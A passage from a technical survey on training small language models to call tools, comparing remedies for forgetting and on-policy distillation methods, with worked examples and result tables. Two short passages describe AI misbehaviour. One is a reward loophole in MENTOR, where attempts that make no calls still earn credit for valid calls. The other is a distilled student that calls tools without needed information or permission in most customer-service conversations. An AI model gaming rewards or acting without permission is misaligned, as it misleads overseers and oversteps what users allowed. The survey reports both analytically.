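In the MedCalc experiment, the L2 penalty made little difference at either rate, perhaps because it was too weak. Averaging kept the most general ability but lost much of the new skill. Averaging at the higher rate scored 40.1 on MedCalc and 64.4 on the general tests, worse on both than plain SFT at the lower rate. A different $\alpha$ would have given a different balance between general ability and the new skill.

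LoRA limits the changes training can make. The matrix it adds, $sBA$, has no effect on an input $x$ with $Ax = 0$. At rank 16, $A$ reduces an input of, say, 2,000 numbers to 16, and the change depends only on those 16. If chemistry questions produce inputs that $A$ maps close to zero, the model treats them almost as before. The same limit leaves less room for learning the new task. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reports both effects.

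The results for the two Qwen models fit that title. At the higher learning rate, they scored 56.7 and 75.7 on the general tests with LoRA, compared with 33.4 and 54.3 with plain SFT. On MedCalc, they scored only 17.3 and 23.7 with LoRA, compared with 54.6 and 57.8 with plain SFT. Gemma's general score with LoRA was 12.41 at both learning rates, which looks more like a fault in the run or the scoring than gradual forgetting, and it lowers the LoRA averages in the table.

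The comparison also puts LoRA at a disadvantage, because LoRA normally needs higher learning rates. Shemla and colleagues used 0.0002, which is 40 to 200 times the rates in this comparison. The studies in the previous section found no reliable advantage for LoRA at matched levels of learning, which suggests that much of its protection against forgetting probably comes from learning less.

LoRA keeps the original weights, so an application can switch off the added ones for any request that comes without tools. This restores the original model exactly for those requests, but it doesn't help in a conversation that mixes tool calls with general questions.

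*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses such mixed requests by using the fine-tuned model as context for the original model. In experiments on subjects such as mathematics, ordinary SFT lowered general scores by 33.2 points on average, while combining the two models kept the new skill and reduced that loss. Keeping two models in use takes more computation per request, which is a drawback for a student meant to save computation.

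### Giving some tokens less weight

Lin and colleagues' own method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), leaves the data alone and changes how much each token counts. If the student currently gives a target token the probability $p$, TALR multiplies that token's loss by

$$w = \max\left(p^{1/\tau},\ 0.01\right)$$

Tokens to which the student assigns low probability get small weights, because they cause the largest changes to the model. For each batch, the software sets $\tau$ to the median of the examples' average losses. It recomputes the weights at each update, so a token's weight rises as the student assigns it a higher probability.

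The shortened call `get_forecast("Lyon")` shows what this does to a tool call. Its average loss was 0.21. If $\tau$ is also 0.21, the weights are:

| Target token | Probability | Ordinary loss | TALR weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get` | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.04 | 0.026 |
| `_forecast` | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.35 | 0.077 |
| `("` | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.95 | 0.010 |
| `Lyon` | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.61 | 0.064 |
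| `")` | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.91 | 0.018 |

The first token's share of the loss falls from two thirds to 13%. At this token the student chooses between calling the tool and writing prose, and that choice is often what a developer most wants to teach. TALR would therefore make the student learn it more slowly.

On MedCalc, the students eventually learned the hard tokens. The share of target tokens with a probability under 0.05 dropped sharply in the first pass through the data and was near zero in the second. But the results depend heavily on $\tau$. With $\tau$ fixed at 1, Qwen3-4B never got above 21.7% on MedCalc, compared with 58.3% when $\tau$ adapted to the batch.

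TALR helped most at the higher learning rate, where it added 12 points of general ability and lost 1.7 points on MedCalc. At the lower rate it added 2.5 points of general ability but lost 3.3 on MedCalc. Lin and colleagues conclude that no method they tried, including their own, removes the conflict between learning the new task and keeping the old abilities. They recommend lowering the learning rate first and adding TALR if that is not enough.

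*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) also considers entropy, a measure of how spread out the student's probabilities are, when choosing which tokens to discount. If the student splits its probability between `get` and the start of a sentence, the entropy is high and the student still has something to learn. If it gives 97% to another token and 2% to the target, the entropy is low and the target contradicts a confident prediction. The method reduces the weight of the second kind of token, which the paper identifies as a main source of forgetting.

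For tool calls, this would not down-weight the `get` token. It could still down-weight an unfamiliar tool name that the student must copy from the schema, if the student assigns high probability to a more common one.

### Targets in the student's own words

Rewriting the answers can also reduce the number of improbable tokens. In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether unfamiliar text causes forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on 23 equal-sized mathematics, code and general datasets, and measured how far each one moved the model's output from the original. Models that moved further tended to forget more on five tests of science, knowledge and coding (a rank correlation of −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect match).

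In a second experiment, the team trained the student on the same mathematics problems with three kinds of solution: the long reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, R1's final solution without the reasoning, and the student's own correct solutions. The student did best on mathematics and kept the most coding ability when trained on its own solutions. It kept the least coding ability when trained on R1's full reasoning.

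Zhu and colleagues trace the idea of using the model's own text to Yang and colleagues (2024), who used data generated by the model to narrow the gap between the fine-tuning answers and what the model would have written. The developer gives the student a request and the teacher's answer, asks it to restate the answer in its own words, and uses the restated version as the training target.

When the student rewrites a tool record, it can change only the reasoning and the final reply. A teacher might close the Lyon record with "Based on the forecast data retrieved, precipitation appears highly probable", which the student might restate as "Rain is likely in Lyon that day, with an 80% chance". A program should compare the tool call with the original and discard any record in which it differs.

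When Koh and colleagues had very small models rewrite answers, accuracy fell to about 60%, and 8.2% of the rewrites had lost their reasoning. Their method, SynthSelf, therefore used a somewhat larger model of the same family, Qwen2.5-7B or 14B, which is likely to phrase things as the student does. The larger model restated each answer, a program kept only the rewrites whose final answer matched the original, and the students trained on these with ordinary SFT.

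They tested it on ToolAlpaca with Qwen2.5 students of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the three students. In the distillation rows, the same larger models answered the requests without seeing the original answer. The last column is the average score on 14 tests of general ability, on which the untrained students scored 42.8.

| Training answers | Tool accuracy | General tests |
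|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 54.6 | 38.9 |
| Distillation from the 7B model | 49.9 | 41.0 |
| Distillation from the 14B model | 54.3 | 41.7 |
| Rewrites by the 7B model | 55.7 | 40.5 |
| Rewrites by the 14B model | 60.1 | 41.2 |

Training on the original answers lowered the students' general ability by 3.9 points. Rewriting the answers prevented between two fifths and three fifths of that loss. Ordinary distillation from a teacher in the same model family prevented slightly more, which suggests that a developer can avoid much of the loss by choosing a teacher related to the student. The advantage of showing the larger model the original answer was better tool use.

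Using stronger models from outside the family made the rewrites more accurate but the students no better. Gemma 4 31B got 99.3% of the tool answers right, compared with 84.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, but students trained on their rewrites scored 56.0 and 55.7 respectively. Students trained on rewrites by Qwen3.5-27B, from a later generation of the Qwen family, scored 50.5. The students assigned lower probability to the stronger models' text, which may have cancelled out the gain in accuracy.

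The tool scores should be read with caution. They are all multiples of 1/97, which implies a test of 97 requests. Across the three students, the best method produced 16 more correct answers out of 291 than training on the original answers did, and the whole net gain came from the smallest student. The matching step also discarded about a sixth of the tool examples, probably including many of the harder ones.

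Zhu and colleagues kept the original text and softened the target instead. In their Gold-Conditioned Distillation, a slowly updated copy of the student reads the request with the correct answer in its prompt. At each position in that answer, the copy produces probabilities for all possible next tokens, and the student learns to match them:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid x, y, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

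Here $y$ is the correct answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part before position $t$. Ordinary SFT pushes the probability of every alternative token towards zero, even that of a harmless synonym, while this loss lets some alternatives keep some probability. At positions where the copy's predictions were uncertain, the student gave the correct token a probability of 0.86, compared with 0.94 after SFT.

| Student | Tool accuracy, SFT | Tool accuracy, softened | General tests, untrained | General tests, SFT | General tests, softened |
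|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.8 | 66.3 | 64.4 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 62.9 | 71.1 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 62.9 | 65.0 | 63.6 | 60.8 | 61.2 |

The method mainly improved tool use. It reduced the loss of general ability by at most 0.8 points, and on IFEval, where the loss was largest, the two smaller students scored lower with it than with SFT.

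Both papers train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on ToolAlpaca, but plain SFT scored 66.0 in one and 60.8 in the other, a gap of about five requests. Softened targets improved the same student's score by about as much, so differences in ordinary settings can matter as much as the method.

### When the reasoning swamps the call

Many developers now have the teacher write its reasoning before each call. The reasoning is much longer than the call, and ordinary SFT gives every token the same weight. In *FunReason*, later renamed BalanceSFT, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, add its reasoning to APIGen's 60,000 requests. The reasoning averaged 351 tokens and the call 31.

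Suppose a record has 300 reasoning tokens with an average loss of 0.4 and 20 call tokens with an average loss of 0.5. The ordinary loss is

$$\frac{300}{320}\times 0.4 + \frac{20}{320}\times 0.5 = 0.375 + 0.031 = 0.406$$

The call accounts for about 8% of the total. Halving its loss would lower the total by 0.016, and the student could get the same reduction by predicting the reasoning 4% better, for instance by picking up the teacher's favourite phrases. Hao and colleagues average the two parts separately and weight them:

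$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{reasoning}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{call}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, halving the call's loss lowers the total by 0.125, eight times as much as before. Ordinary SFT corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.94 in this example. As the team raised $\alpha$, accuracy on BFCL's live prompts rose, then fell before $\alpha$ reached the ordinary weighting, so both parts need substantial weight.

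Training with this loss is the first stage. The student then answers the requests again, QwQ-32B checks and corrects its reasoning and calls, and the student trains on the corrected answers. The table compares the complete method with ordinary SFT for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. MBPP is a second set of programming problems.

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary SFT | Complete method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL live prompts | 69.8 | 77.6 | 80.3 |
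| HumanEval | 86.6 | 47.0 | 84.1 |
| MBPP | 81.2 | 69.0 | 79.4 |

After ordinary SFT, the model no longer solved 65 of the 142 HumanEval problems it had solved before, compared with 4 after the complete method. This is the largest reduction in forgetting of general ability among these experiments on tool data. It is unclear how much of the reduction comes from the balanced loss, because the second stage trains the student partly on its own text, which Koh and colleagues' results suggest would protect general ability anyway. The team tested only programming, so the effect on knowledge or instruction following is unknown.

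The balanced loss and TALR can conflict, because the balanced loss raises the weight of the call while TALR lowers the weight of any call token to which the student assigns a low probability. A developer who combines them should check that the student still learns to start a call.

### Costs and evidence

The remedies appear below roughly in the order in which a developer would try them.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs | Evidence |
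|---|---|---|---|
| General data in the mixture | The abilities that the added data exercises | Longer training and a search for the right share | Good, on tool data; the best share is uncertain |
| Lower learning rate | General ability broadly | Sometimes more updates and a slightly weaker new skill | Strong effect, but mainly on medical and shopping data |
| L2 penalty | Little at the strength tested | A copy of the original weights during training | Weak, not on tool data |
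| Averaging with the original model | General ability broadly | Much of the new skill | Moderate, not on tool data |
| LoRA | The original weights, and often some general ability | Often some of the new skill | Mixed; the direct comparison used no tool data |
| TALR | General ability at higher learning rates | A little of the new skill, and possibly slower learning of when to call | Moderate, not on tool data |
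| Rewritten targets | Part of the general ability | A larger model of the same family, and discarded examples | Moderate, on tool data, with a very small tool test |
| Softened targets | Very little general ability, though tool use improves | A second copy of the model during training | Weak for retention, on tool data |
| Balanced loss with self-refinement | Programming ability | A second round of data and training | Large effect on tool data, from one student; the loss alone is untested for retention |

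## Training on the student's own attempts

Most of the remedies so far still train the student on fixed text, even when a related model has reworded it. In use, the student has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes.

### How one mistake leads to others

A student trained only on the teacher's runs never sees the error message that follows a badly written date such as "12 March". Its next step after such a message is more likely to be wrong too, and a second mistake takes it further from its training data. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* calls this compounding error.

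The damage grows quickly with the length of the task if the student can't recover from its mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake at 1% of the steps that resemble its training data. If it recovers immediately each time, it spends an average of 0.1 steps off course in a 10-step task and 0.2 in a 20-step task. If it never recovers, the average is about 0.5 steps in the 10-step task and 2.0 in the 20-step task. Doubling the length therefore doubles the damage when the student recovers immediately and nearly quadruples it when the student never does. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that a learner with an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step can lose an amount proportional to $\epsilon H^2$ over $H$ steps.

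*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proposed a remedy in which the learner acts, an expert shows what it would have done in the situations the learner reached, and the learner trains on those corrections. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. But the 2020 paper proves that in the worst case, even a learner that can consult the expert freely can't avoid the quadratic growth. The method helps when the student can still correct a mistake, which is possible after writing a date badly but not after emailing the wrong person.

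### Forward and reverse KL divergence

To learn from a teacher's probabilities, the student needs a measure of how far its own probabilities are from them. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. For a teacher with probabilities $P_T$ and a student with probabilities $P_S$,

$$\text{forward: } \sum_y P_T(y)\log\frac{P_T(y)}{P_S(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_y P_S(y)\log\frac{P_S(y)}{P_T(y)}$$

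The forward divergence averages over the teacher's outputs, and the reverse divergence averages over the student's. SFT on answers sampled from the teacher amounts to minimising the forward divergence.

The difference matters when a request has two valid answers. Suppose an application has two weather tools, and `get_forecast(city="Lyon")` and `search_weather(query="Lyon")` both work. The teacher uses each about half the time. A student that mixes the two calls might write `get_forecast(query="Lyon")`, which fails. The table compares two invented students, neither of which matches the teacher exactly.

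| | `get_forecast(city=…)` | `search_weather(query=…)` | `get_forecast(query=…)`, fails | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Student that settled on one tool | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Student that mixes the two | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The student that mixes the tools is much closer to the teacher by the forward measure, although 30% of its calls fail. The student that settled on one tool scores badly on that measure because it almost never makes the second valid call, but it is closer by the reverse measure, and 99% of its calls work. A student that could copy the teacher perfectly would score zero on both, so the choice of measure matters most for students too small to do that.

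### The training loop

On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse divergence, because the student's own attempts supply the average over what the student would write. One round goes as follows:

1. The training software gives the student a request and the tool schemas.
2. The student writes an attempt. When it makes a call, a program runs the tool and adds the result to the record, and the student continues.
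3. The teacher reads the finished record. It writes nothing, but computes the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote.
4. For each of those tokens, the software computes $\log P_S - \log P_T$. Averaged over the student's possible choices, this equals the reverse KL at that position.
5. An update makes tokens less likely where the student's probability was too high by the teacher's standard, and more likely where it was too low.
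6. The software discards the attempts, and the updated student writes new ones.

If the student gives "12 March" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.01, their log probabilities differ by log 40, or about 3.7, and the update pushes the student's probability for that date down strongly.

RL replaces the teacher's probabilities with a reward for the whole attempt. Several of the methods below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the student makes a few attempts at the same request and learns from how they compare. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, and the update raises or lowers the probability of every token in each attempt accordingly. If all four attempts fail equally, as often happens with small students, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from them.

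Scoring the student's attempts also can't easily teach the student facts it lacks. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports that four models learned new procedures from a teacher in synthetic experiments, with over 95% of their attempts matching exactly. When the answers depended on facts that only the teacher had, no model scored above about 30%. The method therefore suits a student that reads its tools from the prompt better than one that has to memorise them.

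### Rewarding the right tools in any order

Choi and colleagues designed MENTOR for small students that learn too little from ordinary rewards. They first tried two existing kinds of reward. A student rewarded only for its final answer gradually stopped using tools. A student rewarded for matching the teacher's exact sequence of calls used tools but kept making invalid calls.

MENTOR's reward is a weighted sum of the three parts mentioned earlier, each worth 0 or 1:

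$$R = w_c R_c + w_a R_a + w_v R_v$$

$R_c$ is for reaching the teacher's answer, $R_a$ for using the same set of tools, any number of times, and $R_v$ for making only calls that run. Suppose the teacher looked up trains and then the weather, and the student makes these attempts:

| Student's attempt | Answer, $R_c$ | Same tools, $R_a$ | Valid calls, $R_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather first, then trains; right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
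| Both tools, with one failed call that it corrects; right answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weather only; wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No calls; wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A reward for exact matching would penalise the first attempt, although the order of the lookups makes no difference. The last attempt makes no calls, so under the formula it has no invalid ones and earns the validity point. This loophole may explain why a 7-billion-parameter student scored 8.6% on questions that require searching when the team rewarded only correct answers and valid calls, compared with 18.2% when they rewarded correct answers alone.

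The teacher was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the team kept only the teacher's runs that reached the right answer. The students trained on mathematics problems with Python tools. Choi and colleagues tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, and on BFCL V4 and three sets of search questions, which use tools the students had not trained on. The table gives average scores for the two Qwen2.5 students.

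| Training | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, BFCL | 1.5B, search | 7B, mathematics | 7B, BFCL | 7B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 21.3 | 26.4 | 14.1 |
| SFT on the teacher's runs | 3.2 | 24.6 | 2.4 | 22.5 | 26.5 | 14.6 |
| RL, answer only | 6.7 | 25.1 | 7.6 | 26.1 | 32.9 | 18.9 |
| RL, strict matching | 7.0 | 24.9 | 6.4 | 26.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 |
| MENTOR | 9.9 | 25.7 | 8.4 | 28.6 | 33.5 | 20.7 |

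MENTOR had the best average on all three kinds of test for both students and for Qwen3 students with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. SFT did not lower any of these averages, so this experiment shows no forgetting, but little of what the students learned carried over to new tools.

Outside mathematics, most of the improvement came from replacing SFT with RL. On BFCL, the 7-billion-parameter student gained 6.4 points when answer-only RL replaced SFT, and MENTOR's extra rewards added 0.6. The extra rewards also added about 0.6 for each of the other three students. A difference of 0.6 is weak evidence that the extra rewards help, because the same MENTOR recipe scored 31.5 on BFCL with the 7-billion-parameter student in a separate comparison of reward designs, two points below its score in the table. MENTOR also came first in that comparison, however.

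The students could already write tool calls that run. For models that can't, Choi and colleagues recommend a short round of SFT first to teach the format.

### Partial credit for a very small student

STAR (Ni et al., ICLR 2026) trains a 600-million-parameter model to call functions. It first trains an 8-billion-parameter teacher with RL on the tool data. The student then learns off-policy from the teacher's probabilities on text the teacher wrote, and finishes with on-policy RL on its own attempts.

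To save computation, the teacher passes on only its 100 most probable tokens at each position. Training with the reverse KL divergence on this shortened list collapsed. The team traced the collapse to tokens outside the list, to which the student may give some probability although the teacher has supplied no value for comparison. A stabilised version avoided the collapse, but students trained with it varied their answers less and gained less from the later RL. RL can reward a good call only if the student sometimes tries it, so a student that has settled on one tool has less to learn from.

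The team therefore used the forward divergence over the teacher's list $V_k$, and added a penalty for tokens that are among the student's own most probable ($V_m$) but missing from the teacher's list:

$$L = \sum_{v\in V_k} P_T(v)\log\frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{v\in V_m\setminus V_k} P_S(v)$$

If the student gives a probability of 0.2 to a token that the teacher's list omits, the penalty adds $0.2\lambda$ to the loss. Unlikely tokens outside both lists carry no penalty, which leaves some room for exploration.

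The RL stage gives partial credit for tool calls. If the reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` and the student writes `k=15`, two of the three arguments match, so the call has a similarity of 2/3. An all-or-nothing reward would give zero. Extra or missing calls lower the reward, and a badly formatted reply receives −1. Plain-language replies get credit for sharing words with a reference reply, so a correct refusal in different words may get little.

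The table gives scores on version 3 of BFCL and on ACEBench, another tool-calling test, which requires its own output format.

| Training of Qwen3-0.6B | BFCL | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 27.2 |
| SFT on the original answers | 44.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers with reasoning | 47.6 | 28.7 |
| Distillation with the penalty | 49.8 | 39.0 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers, then RL | 50.4 | 38.9 |
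| Distillation with the penalty, then RL (STAR) | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| On-policy distillation with RL | 47.3 | 40.1 |

SFT on the original answers reduced the ACEBench score to almost zero, probably because the student kept to the format of its training data. On BFCL, STAR scored only 1.3 points higher than SFT followed by RL, but on ACEBench it scored 14.1 points higher. On-policy distillation from the same teacher left the BFCL score unchanged, so training on the student's own attempts did not always improve results.

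### Teacher feedback where the student fails

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints*, combine all three signals: rewards, the teacher's probabilities on the student's attempts, and SFT on the teacher's own answers. Their method, SeTPO, starts with GRPO. If an attempt earns a low reward, the teacher scores its tokens, and the advantage $A$ that all tokens in the attempt share becomes a separate value for each token $t$:

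$$A'_t = A - \beta\,(\log P_S - \log P_T)$$

Suppose all four attempts at a weather question call `find_trains` and earn the same low reward. GRPO alone would give every token an advantage of zero. If the student gave the first token of `find_trains` a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token's advantage becomes −2.48 (with $\beta = 1$, the team's setting). Training then makes the student less likely to choose that tool. Attempts with high rewards keep their ordinary advantages, so training doesn't push the student to imitate the teacher where it already succeeds.

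The SFT loss continues throughout with a weight of 0.1. When the team removed it, the student kept getting better at choosing calls but stopped writing them in the required format.

The name of the paper comes from a proof about an idealised version of this mixture, which maximises

$$F(p) = \mathbb{E}_p[R] - a\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) - b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $p$ is the student's distribution, $q$ is the teacher's and $R$ is the reward. If the student copies the teacher exactly, both penalties are zero and $F$ equals the teacher's average reward. The best possible student scores at least that much on $F$, and the penalties can't be negative, so its reward is at least the teacher's. It also keeps at least a fraction $b/(b+\Delta_R)$ of the probability that the teacher gives to any response, where $\Delta_R$ is the range of the rewards. With $b = 1$ and $\Delta_R = 1$, that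 is half. The proof assumes that the student can represent any distribution, which a very small model can't.

The Qwen2.5 students learned from teachers in the same family, using 3,920 examples mostly from ToolACE and APIGen-style data. API-Bank also tests tool calls.

| Student (teacher) | Test | Untrained | SFT | RL only | On-policy distillation only | SeTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (1.5B) | BFCL V4 | 10.4 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 19.0 |
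| | API-Bank | 21.1 | 32.7 | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| 1.5B (7B) | BFCL V4 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 19.4 | 22.2 | 24.1 |
| | API-Bank | 52.1 | 58.1 | 54.3 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| 3B (14B) | BFCL V4 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| | API-Bank | 35.2 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 62.1 | 63.8 |

SeTPO had the highest total in every row, but some margins were tiny. For the largest student on BFCL, it scored 25.39, compared with 25.37 for SFT followed by RL.

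The smallest student also learned more than its BFCL total shows. Before training, it got no parallel calls right but still scored 10.4 overall, probably because BFCL counted its unreadable answers as correct refusals. RL raised its score on parallel calls to 56% but its total only to 10.7, probably because it had learned to make calls and lost most of the credit it had been getting for unreadable answers.

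The smallest student did better on both tool tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher than with any other teacher tried, including larger ones.

*SOD* (Zhong, Zheng et al., 2026) addresses a different weakness. After several failed calls, the student may be in a situation so unlike the teacher's own work that the teacher's probabilities become a poor guide. The team found that the teacher's uncertainty rose and fluctuated more in the later steps of failing attempts. SOD measures the average difference between the two models at each step and reduces the teacher's influence in proportion. If the difference is 0.2 at the first step and 0.8 at the third, the teacher's feedback on the third step gets a weight of 0.25. On mathematics, science and coding tasks with tools, a student with 600 million parameters averaged 24.2% with SOD, 20.0% with ordinary on-policy distillation and 9.0% with SFT.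 The team did not test ordinary function calling.

This remedy has a cost for compounding error. The teacher's corrections get the least weight in the situations that its own records never cover.

### Whether these students forget less

RL often preserves old abilities better than SFT does, and on-policy distillation, like RL, trains on text the student generates. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether it has the same benefit. They trained Qwen base models on 50,000 mathematics problems and measured how scores changed on five mathematics tests and seven general ones, including MMLU and IFEval. The table averages results from four of their models, which have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

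| Training | Change in mathematics | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +9.6 | −2.8 |
| RL | +8.9 | +0.7 |
| On-policy distillation from a copy trained by SFT | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| On-policy distillation from a copy trained by RL | +9.3 | +0.5 |
| On-policy distillation from Qwen3-14B without mathematics training | +0.9 | −0.8 |

The teacher's training affected forgetting more than whether the student or another model wrote the training text. All the distilled students learned from their own attempts, but those with an SFT-trained teacher forgot almost as much as students trained by SFT. One of them, Qwen3-8B, lost 4.1 points of general ability this way, compared with 2.8 with SFT.

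A larger teacher can pass on the benefit if it was trained on the task with RL. When Qwen3-4B learned from an RL-trained Qwen3-8B, it gained 12.5 points in mathematics and lost 0.2 in general ability. When the teacher was an SFT-trained Qwen3-8B, the gain and the loss were both 1.9 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that RL mostly adjusts behaviour a model already has, while SFT also teaches the habits of whoever wrote the answers, such as opening with "Okay". Ni and colleagues trained their teacher with RL first, which fits this result, though the evidence here comes from mathematics.

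In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of distillation more directly. Their teacher had helpful notes in its prompt, and the student had to learn to do without them. When a 1.7-billion-parameter student was trained on a small navigation game, off-policy distillation lowered its IFEval score from 67.3 to 65.1, while on-policy distillation lowered it only to 67.1. That two-point advantage, about ten prompts, was the largest they found. For an 8-billion-parameter student trained on mathematics problems, the advantage was 0.5 points. The two methods also used different directions of the KL divergence, so even this small advantage may not come from training on the student's own text.

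Gao and colleagues provide evidence from tool data. They tested their students on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, after tool training.

| Student | Untrained | SFT | RL only | On-policy distillation only | SeTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 32.0 | 34.9 | 35.0 | 34.3 | 38.5 |
| 1.5B | 56.7 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 48.1 | 60.9 |
| 3B | 45.8 | 44.3 | 47.1 | 52.8 | 58.9 |

On-policy distillation alone lowered the middle student's score by 8.6 points, more than SFT did, while SeTPO raised all three scores. These scores probably reflect more than arithmetic ability, since the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored below the 1.5-billion one. Some of the gains may come from answering in a format the scorer can parse.

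Training on the student's own attempts is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. RL with a reward for correct results has the best record of preventing it, and distillation does nearly as well when the teacher has learned the task by RL.

### Drift towards calling that the loss does not show

On-policy training can also introduce new faults. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* examines a 9-billion-parameter student with two teachers, one for tool calls and one for ordinary replies. The student made 91.5% of the necessary calls but called a tool on 14.2% of requests that needed only a reply. A student trained by SFT on the same mixture made 75.5% of the necessary calls and called a tool on 4.9% of such requests.

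The cause was again a shortened list. Each teacher passed on only its 32 most probable tokens, which together held 99.99% of the reply teacher's probability. The token that opens a tool call was so unlikely for that teacher that it made the list on only 2 of 500 requests. When the token was missing from the list, the reply teacher could not directly lower its probability, even if the student gave it 0.2 on a request that called for a reply in words. The tool teacher, meanwhile, raised that probability on every request it handled.

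The problem did not show up in the total loss. The researchers compared how much each teacher contributed to the loss and found no reliable difference in either direction. A developer would have to count needless tool calls to detect the problem.

Adding the missing token to the list at the start of each reply hardly helped, because the student called the tool later in its reply. Adding it at every position cut needless calls to 3.7%, but the student made only 79.1% of the necessary ones. A milder remedy combines the teacher's 32 most probable tokens with the student's. With this remedy, needless calls were 7.4% and the student made 87.0% of the necessary ones, but each training step took 16% longer. Ni and colleagues' penalty for tokens that only the student considers probable targets the same gap, although they did not test it with two teachers.

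### Skills and habits lost during training

A student can also lose skills during an RL run. In *Agentic-OPD* (2026), Bian, Gong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool and saved a copy every five steps, 100 copies in all. The final copy solved 2,808 of the validation questions, but 4,553 questions, 62% more, were solved by at least three copies.

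That gap overstates the loss, because 100 copies have many chances to succeed by luck. A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each of 100 independent attempts would succeed at least three times in 88% of cases. The saved copies are not independent, but luck probably still inflates the figure.

The team's remedy gives a better idea of what the model lost. They used the saved copies as teachers for the best one, the student. At each stage, they chose the copy that solved the most questions the student was failing. That copy gave feedback only on the student's failed attempts at problems where it did better than the student. This raised average accuracy on seven search tests by 2.6 to 7.4 points over RL alone, depending on the model. Developers who use RL therefore have good reason to keep the intermediate copies, which only take up storage.

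Distillation can change how a student works as well as what it can solve. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one kind of task and tested it on others. (ReAct means alternating between reasoning and acting.) After training on mathematics without tools, the share of problems on which the student tried an available code interpreter fell from 70.4% to 14.4%. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 16.7% to 38.0%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change.

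Training on Alfworld, the household game, did much more harm. The student's success in τ²-Bench, the simulated customer service test, fell from 41.5% to 6.6%. In Alfworld, a model learns about its surroundings by acting, but in customer service it often has to ask and wait for an answer. The trained student asked a customer for a user ID and, in the same turn, looked up an example ID from the tool's schema. It made tool calls without the information or permission they required in 55.8% of conversations, up from 0.5% before training. Its teacher almost never asked a question and called a tool in the same turn, so checking the teacher would not have revealed the problem.

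Adding τ²-Bench tasks and a teacher for them raised success to 68.9% and removed these premature calls, but this works only for kinds of task a developer thinks to include. The team instead tried leaving out the 5% of tokens whose probability the teacher's own RL had lowered most. Success after 20 updates was then 29.9%, up from 11.5% with all tokens included but still well below the original model's 41.5%.

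### What the training requires

A teacher can score a student's text only if the developer has access to the teacher's token probabilities. Developers can easily get these from an open model on their own hardware, but a closed service may return only text or a short list of likely tokens. MENTOR avoids this problem because its reward requires only the teacher's finished runs.

| Method | What the teacher supplies | Whether tools run during training |
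|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's records | Text | No |
| MENTOR | Text | Yes |
| STAR | Text and its 100 most probable tokens at each position | No; a program compares calls with references |
| SeTPO | Text and the probability of each token in the student's failed attempts | No; a program compares calls with references |
| SOD | The probability of each token the student wrote | Yes |

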